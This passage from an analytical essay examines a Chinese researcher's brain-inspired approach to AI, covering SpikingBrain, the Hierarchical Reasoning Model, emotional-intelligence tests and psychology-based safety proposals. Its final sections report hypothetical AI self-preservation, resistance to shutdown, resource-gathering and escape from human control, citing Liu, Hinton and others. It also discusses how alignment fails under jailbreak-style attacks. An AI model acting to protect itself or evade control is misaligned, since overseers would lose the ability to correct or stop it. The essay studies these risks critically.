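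The fly is in some ways a more encouraging precedent. After researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation with very simple neurons and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. So a crude simulation can be informative if the wiring is right. Liu's project, by contrast, has good recordings of activity but no comparable map of the wiring.

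The profile mentions no findings from the digital brain and no AI system improved by it. It describes a laboratory a little over a year old, with work under way. Liu's group may have published results that Zhou leaves out, but the project can't yet count as evidence for Liu's view of AI.

Even with a perfect digital mouse, researchers would still have to work out which of its features make it intelligent and which merely keep it alive. There may also be a shorter route. In 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues took some principles from the worm's nervous system, without simulating the whole worm, and built a controller of 19 artificial neurons that could keep a car in its lane. An ordinary vision network processed the camera images.

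### SpikingBrain

Other researchers have already built large AI systems on ideas from the brain. The most ambitious in China is SpikingBrain (*Shunxi*), from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Li Guoqi, who leads the project, criticizes large models on grounds similar to Liu's. He says in Zhao Guangli's China Science Daily article *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (2026) that these models treat each neuron as a simple point and rely on having vast numbers of them. Li's team wanted each unit to have complex internal dynamics, as a biological neuron does.

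*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which changes the transformer in two main ways. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The smaller SpikingBrain model, with 7 billion parameters, alternates between looking back at only the most recent 4,000 or so tokens and keeping a running summary of fixed size, both of which take less computation. Pan and colleagues compare the summary to human memory, which also compresses the past.

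The other change is spiking. Biological neurons send brief pulses and are otherwise silent, whereas a unit in an ordinary network passes on a number every time. SpikingBrain converts each number into a count of pulses by dividing it by a threshold and rounding:

pulses = round(signal ÷ threshold)

The threshold rises and falls with the average strength of the signals. If the threshold is 0.5, a signal of 1.6 becomes three pulses. A chip designed for this could stay idle wherever the pulse count is zero and replace multiplications with additions. On an ordinary chip, the program uses the number 3 instead of three separate pulses.

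The neurons Pan and colleagues used are far simpler than neurons with complex internal dynamics. The usual simplified model of a biological neuron has a charge that leaks away over time, and they removed the leak because it made training harder and less stable. What remains is very similar to quantization, a standard way to save memory and energy by rounding a model's numbers. It may well be good engineering, but it doesn't test whether complex neurons make a network more intelligent.

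Most of the training behind SpikingBrain also took place before it was a brain-inspired model. The team started from Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and converted it by training on about 150 billion more. The team says this is about 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch, but that reduction depends on having a trained transformer to start from.

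The conversion made the model somewhat less capable. Its score fell from 74.2 to 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 81.6 to 69.8 on C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent. The lower scores are from before spiking was added, which reduced them by about another percentage point on average. A version with 76 billion parameters scored much closer to Qwen2.5-7B, but it has ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B and uses 12 billion of them on each token.

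The gain is in speed on very long texts. With an input of a million tokens, SpikingBrain produced its first token 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B. China Science Daily reports a figure of over 100 times at four million tokens, but this is an extrapolation, since the team lacked the resources to run Qwen at that length. The speed comes from attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes. Developers with no particular interest in the brain use similar mixtures of attention for the same reason.

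Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, report a better compromise. They converted a newer transformer, Qwen3-4B, with only 14 billion tokens of continued training before the final fine-tuning. The converted model averaged 66.3 on eight tests, against 69.6 for Qwen3-4B, and was about ten times as fast at four million tokens. To decide which layers could use the type of attention that needs the least computation, the team replaced them one at a time and measured how much the scores fell. This method is sensible but doesn't draw on neuroscience. The model is much weaker than Qwen's reasoning model at hard mathematics. Its best version scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, against 76.7% for Qwen's.

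The energy savings remain mostly theoretical. In 2025 the team estimated that spiking would cut the energy of each basic operation by 85% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, assuming ideal hardware. When they simulated an actual chip design for the second version, it used 46% to 48% less power than an 8-bit equivalent. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the second is probably the better guide. Achieving that on real chips would be a substantial saving, and would support Liu's complaint about energy more than their claim about intelligence.

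Li told China Science Daily that the hardest part is knowing that the direction has value while admitting that it is "still far from really working" (translated).

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a better test of Liu's claim, because its designers trained it from scratch and expected its brain-like structure to make it reason better. Most of them work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, but one of the lead authors, Sen Song, is at the same Tsinghua brain laboratory as Liu.

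In the cortex, higher areas tend to work slowly and combine information over longer periods, while lower areas process detail quickly. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that imitates this with two modules. The fast module updates several times, using the problem and the slow module's current state. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result, and the fast module starts again from this new context. After several such cycles, the model gives an answer. An outer loop can feed the model's internal state back in for another round, and the model learns when to stop. Both modules are built from transformer blocks, so only their arrangement is modelled on the brain.

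HRM has only 27 million parameters. Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM was trained on about 1,000 examples and scored 40.3%, ahead of much larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 34.5%. It was also nearly perfect at very hard Sudoku. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that this result also came from training on 1,000 examples, but the Sudoku dataset they name there has 3.8 million.

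The designers also looked for signs that the trained model had come to resemble a brain. They measured how many independent dimensions each module's activity used, and got about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. The ratio, about 3, is similar to the 2.25 measured between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the resemblance makes the model perform well.

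ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, investigated the cause more directly in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It confirmed that the model was impressive for its size, scoring 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. Since HRM also does more computation, even those five points may not be due to the hierarchy.

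The outer loop made much more difference. One round of refinement raised the model's score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

ARC Prize also found that HRM's reasoning was narrower than the headline score suggests. The model is trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, though not the answers, and it learns a separate label for each puzzle. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. When the analysts trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. So most of its ability came from training on those puzzles' examples, which a person doesn't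 need to do.

Defenders of brain-inspired design can reasonably reply that the outer loop is brain-inspired too. Wang and colleagues list feedback connections among the three principles they took from the brain, and long-range feedback is among the structures Liu apparently thinks transformers lack. The experiment supports the value of feedback, but ARC Prize notes that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, so AI researchers already had the idea.

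Later work supports this conclusion. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that credit HRM's gains largely to repetition rather than hierarchy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, the Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with one small network that repeatedly improves its answer. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's size, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It keeps one trace of the original idea, revising its working notes several times for each revision of its answer.

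Whether more of this nesting would help is still unknown. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added a level between fast and slow to HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and the Universal Reasoning Model. They found no consistent improvement. However, they used a single graphics processor and trained the models far less than the original teams had, and all the models, with or without the extra level, solved almost none of the puzzles.

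## What Liu thinks psychology adds: drives, emotion and safety

Besides criticizing the architecture of large models, Liu thinks they lack an inner drive to keep growing, a personality and empathy, which are subjects for psychologists more than for engineers. Most of this comes from Zhou's profile in China Newsweek, which includes little supporting argument. According to Tsinghua University's notice, Liu claimed more broadly in a March 2025 lecture that psychology will play "a crucial role" in ethical safety, in people and machines living together, and in helping society adapt to AI.

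Some AI companies apparently see a role for psychologists too. The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta were recruiting psychologists, philosophers and ethicists to study AI consciousness and welfare (新智元, 2026, *AI真的有意识了吗？*).

### Drive, personality and worldview

Liu traces the human drive to grow to mortality. In Zhou's paraphrase, people instinctively want to leave something of value behind because they die, whereas an AI's learning depends entirely on outside instructions and algorithms. In 2023, Liu counted unlimited lifespan among AI's advantages, arguing that civilisation suffers a break when someone like Einstein dies, while a computer's broken parts can be replaced. If mortality is what drives people to grow, an unlimited lifespan is also a disadvantage, because it leaves AI without that drive.

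Mortality probably isn't necessary for exploration, though. Mice explore too, presumably without thinking about what they'll leave behind. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues gave a program an artificial form of curiosity by rewarding it for reaching situations it couldn't predict. It learned to get through part of a Super Mario level with no reward from the game itself. The programmers chose the curiosity reward, but our own drives also came from outside us, through evolution.

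Liu seems to use "no personality" to mean that large models are good at collecting knowledge but poor at forming values, and have no particular point of view from which to answer a contested social question. But psychologists can measure something like personality in these systems. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test framework that researchers used to measure and shape the personalities of 18 models.

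These personalities also affect moral judgements. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, play good and evil characters, and compared their answers with those of 370 people. The assigned character significantly changed the models' judgements. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) then found that prompts describing an honest and humble, agreeable or conscientious person made three older models less likely to choose the utilitarian option in moral dilemmas. Whether that makes a model safer depends on the dilemma. Liu could fairly reply that a system whose personality changes with the prompt has no personality of its own. That would be a safety problem, because a user can ask for the evil character as easily as the good one.

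Liu is more specific about culture, saying that many large models learned mainly from English text and Western culture, that models around the world hold basically one worldview, and that this could do considerable harm to children who learn from them. There is good evidence for a Western tilt. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT with survey answers from 107 countries and found the models' values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But the claim that all models share one worldview is too strong. Buyl and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese and Western models gave different assessments of political figures, and that the assessments also varied with the language of the prompt. The harm to children is a plausible inference, but there is no study of it in Zhou's profile.

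Liu's group has studied a simpler bias, in a 2021 paper on "AI racism". Tian, Xie and colleagues found that a network trained mostly on white faces was better at identifying white people. The bias reversed when they retrained the network on mostly Asian faces, and disappeared when they used equal numbers of each. A worldview is much harder to balance than a set of photographs, but the result suggests trying more varied data before concluding that a model needs emotions or a different architecture.

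### Emotion and safe decisions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions. Liu strongly agrees, and adds that AI lacks emotion and empathy rather than ability, and that emotion and empathy are the key to safe decisions.

Neurologists have some evidence for Minsky's half of this. In the 1990s, Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues studied patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in emotion. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, but in a gambling game they kept choosing cards that lost them money in the long run. This suggests that emotion helps people look after their own interests. It doesn't show that emotion makes them safe for others, and fear and anger can lead people to do harm.

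Liu's group tried to measure one part of this in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 40 short scenarios, each followed by four emotions, and asked people to divide ten points among the emotions. In one scenario, a girl's model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off, and she then spots a part she could improve. On average, people gave 3.56 points to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated".

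The team took the average answers of 541 students in China as the standard. A person's or model's score was its average distance from that standard, so lower was better. They converted the scores to an emotional quotient (EQ) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test. Of the 18 models tested, three couldn't complete the test and nine had EQs above 100. GPT-4 did best, with an EQ of 117, higher than 89% of the students.

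This method rewards typical answers. Someone who ignored the aeroplane story and gave each emotion 2.5 points would be 1.69 from the standard. On the paper's other example, about a woman with a malignant tumour, the same answer would be 1.12 away. GPT-4's average distance over the whole test was 1.89. Two items are too few to show how well this strategy would do on all 40, but a high EQ on this test is weak evidence of understanding.

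The team also tested whether the models and people found the same scenarios difficult. Koala had the most human-like pattern despite having the lowest EQ, 83, while Vicuna scored 105 with a pattern unlike most people's. Wang and colleagues concluded that some models reach human-level scores by a qualitatively different mechanism. But their cut-off for calling a pattern unlike people's was one standard deviation below the average person's similarity to the group. About 15% of the students also fell below that cut-off, though they were presumably using human mechanisms.

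Later tests were more demanding. EmoBench has 400 multiple-choice questions that also cover what to do about an emotion, and the models of the time still did worse than people, according to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). Newer evidence suggests that models represent emotions in a fairly human way. Zhao Guangli's *硅基生命？研究显示大模型能自发形成“情绪地图”* (2026), in China Science Daily, describes a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers repeatedly showed models three short videos from a set of 2,180 and asked which made the most different emotional impression. They used over 12 million such choices to map how the models sort emotions. The map resembled human ratings and predicted viewers' activity in brain regions involved in social understanding at least as well as those ratings did.

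So a large model can apparently work out what someone feels, but that doesn't mean it cares, and Liu's claim about safety depends on it caring. In 2023, Wang's team assumed that the models had no inner emotional states. An anecdote in China Newsweek illustrates the gap. Li Yuannan, one of Liu's doctoral students, gave an AI one setback after another. It said it was frustrated and didn't want to try again when she asked how it felt, but it kept trying when she didn't ask.

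### Freud and alignment training

The other 2023 paper deals directly with safety. Alignment training usually comes after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Alignment is not sufficient to prevent large language models from generating harmful information*, Yin, Ding and Liu (2023) compare pre-training to Sigmund Freud's id, which consists of primitive drives, and alignment to his super-ego, which consists of society's moral rules. In their account, a large model's id is a "desire for continuity", meaning a tendency to continue a text grammatically and coherently. When a coherent continuation would also be harmful, this tendency conflicts with alignment, and the model sometimes produces the harmful text anyway.

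The evidence was a handful of examples from a few models, with no overall success rate, so it shows that such failures could happen but not how often. The argument also works without Freud. "Desire" is a loose word for a statistical tendency, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already attributed many safety failures to competing training objectives in *Jailbroken*, which Yin and colleagues cite.

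Yin and colleagues argue that engineers can redesign a model, whereas people are left with the conflict evolution gave them. They propose building ethics and empathy into pre-training, and grounding models' concepts in sight, sound and touch as well as words, so that a model would understand the situations to which moral rules apply.

Research since then has mostly supported the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of a reply. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that harmful knowledge from pre-training survives alignment and can resurface under attack.

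The first part of the remedy also looks promising. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered and rewrote a small model's pre-training data to make it safer, and cut the rate of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. However, alignment training can have a deeper effect than Yin and colleagues implied. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Anthropic models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

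Teaching a model moral reasoning in words was enough to help, and none of these results depended on giving it senses or feelings. This is encouraging for safety, but it doesn't support Liu's view that empathy is the key.

### Drives and control

In 2023, Liu worried more about AI having a will of its own than about it lacking one. Liu expected large enough models to become conscious and told Niu and Wang that this was "very frightening" (translated), because a conscious AI might protect itself and escape human control. Liu supported this prediction with integrated information theory, according to which a conscious system generates more information as a whole than its parts do separately. But the theory is poor support for the prediction, because its founder, Giulio Tononi, and Christof Koch argue that consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure. On their view, software on an ordinary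 digital computer would not be conscious, however large it was.

Liu was calmer when asked whether AI might destroy humanity. They said most people who see an ant don't step on it, and AI would be so far ahead of us that our fate wouldn't concern it. This isn't very reassuring, since builders pave over ants' nests without wishing the ants harm. Liu also expected people to merge with AI by uploading their memories and personalities. If humanity did end, they thought, civilisation would carry on in a new vehicle, as a driver does after replacing a worn-out car. This argument gives a reason not to mourn the loss of control, but it doesn't help prevent that loss.

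By 2026, Liu counted the lack of an inner drive as a defect. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because today's models could lack a drive that later ones acquire, but they conflict as advice to engineers. A system that wants to keep growing has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, and if its drive came from something like a fear of death, self-protection would be part of the design.

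Geoffrey Hinton thinks the danger arises even without such a design. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as telling a Shanghai audience that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. An agent can't finish a task if someone shuts it down, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay running. If Hinton is right, the lack of the drive Liu describes offers little protection now, and adding that drive would make the problem worse.

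Empathy might offset the risk. Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have something like maternal instincts, since a mother is the best example of a more intelligent being influenced by a less intelligent one. Liu also calls empathy the key to safe decisions, but doesn't explain in the 2023 interview or the China Newsweek profile how it would restrain a drive to grow. The 2023 paper comes closer to an explanation. Yin and colleagues wanted models to acquire a desire for empathy and for principles like Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the third law, a robot must protect itself unless this would harm people or mean disobeying them, so self-protection is allowed but has the lowest priority. Nobody yet knows how to make a large model follow such a ranking reliably, and many of Asimov's stories are about how the laws go wrong.

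Giving a machine empathy also poses a difficulty. Researchers at the University of Southern California, whose work Crable describes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, think empathy may require a sense of personal vulnerability. This is plausible because a being that can be hurt has some basis for understanding what hurt means to others. But it also has something to protect, which worried Liu in 2023. Human empathy is a flawed model, too. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* that it favours people close to us or like us, and a mother may do terrible things to others for her child's sake.

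Several critics would rather not give AI human-like motives, or would tightly restrict them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's maternal framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Huang Tiejun of BAAI co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021), which lists uncontrollable autonomous consciousness among the main dangers of AGI and recommends strictly limiting the system's basic values and selecting its motives.

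Liu could answer that a system without drives would never become fully intelligent, so Bengio's proposal would achieve safety only by giving up on AGI. Liu's own example of FARS, the automated research system, makes this harder to believe, because FARS seems to work without any fear of death. By Liu's account, it reads the literature, finds a problem, designs and checks an experiment, and writes the paper without human involvement.
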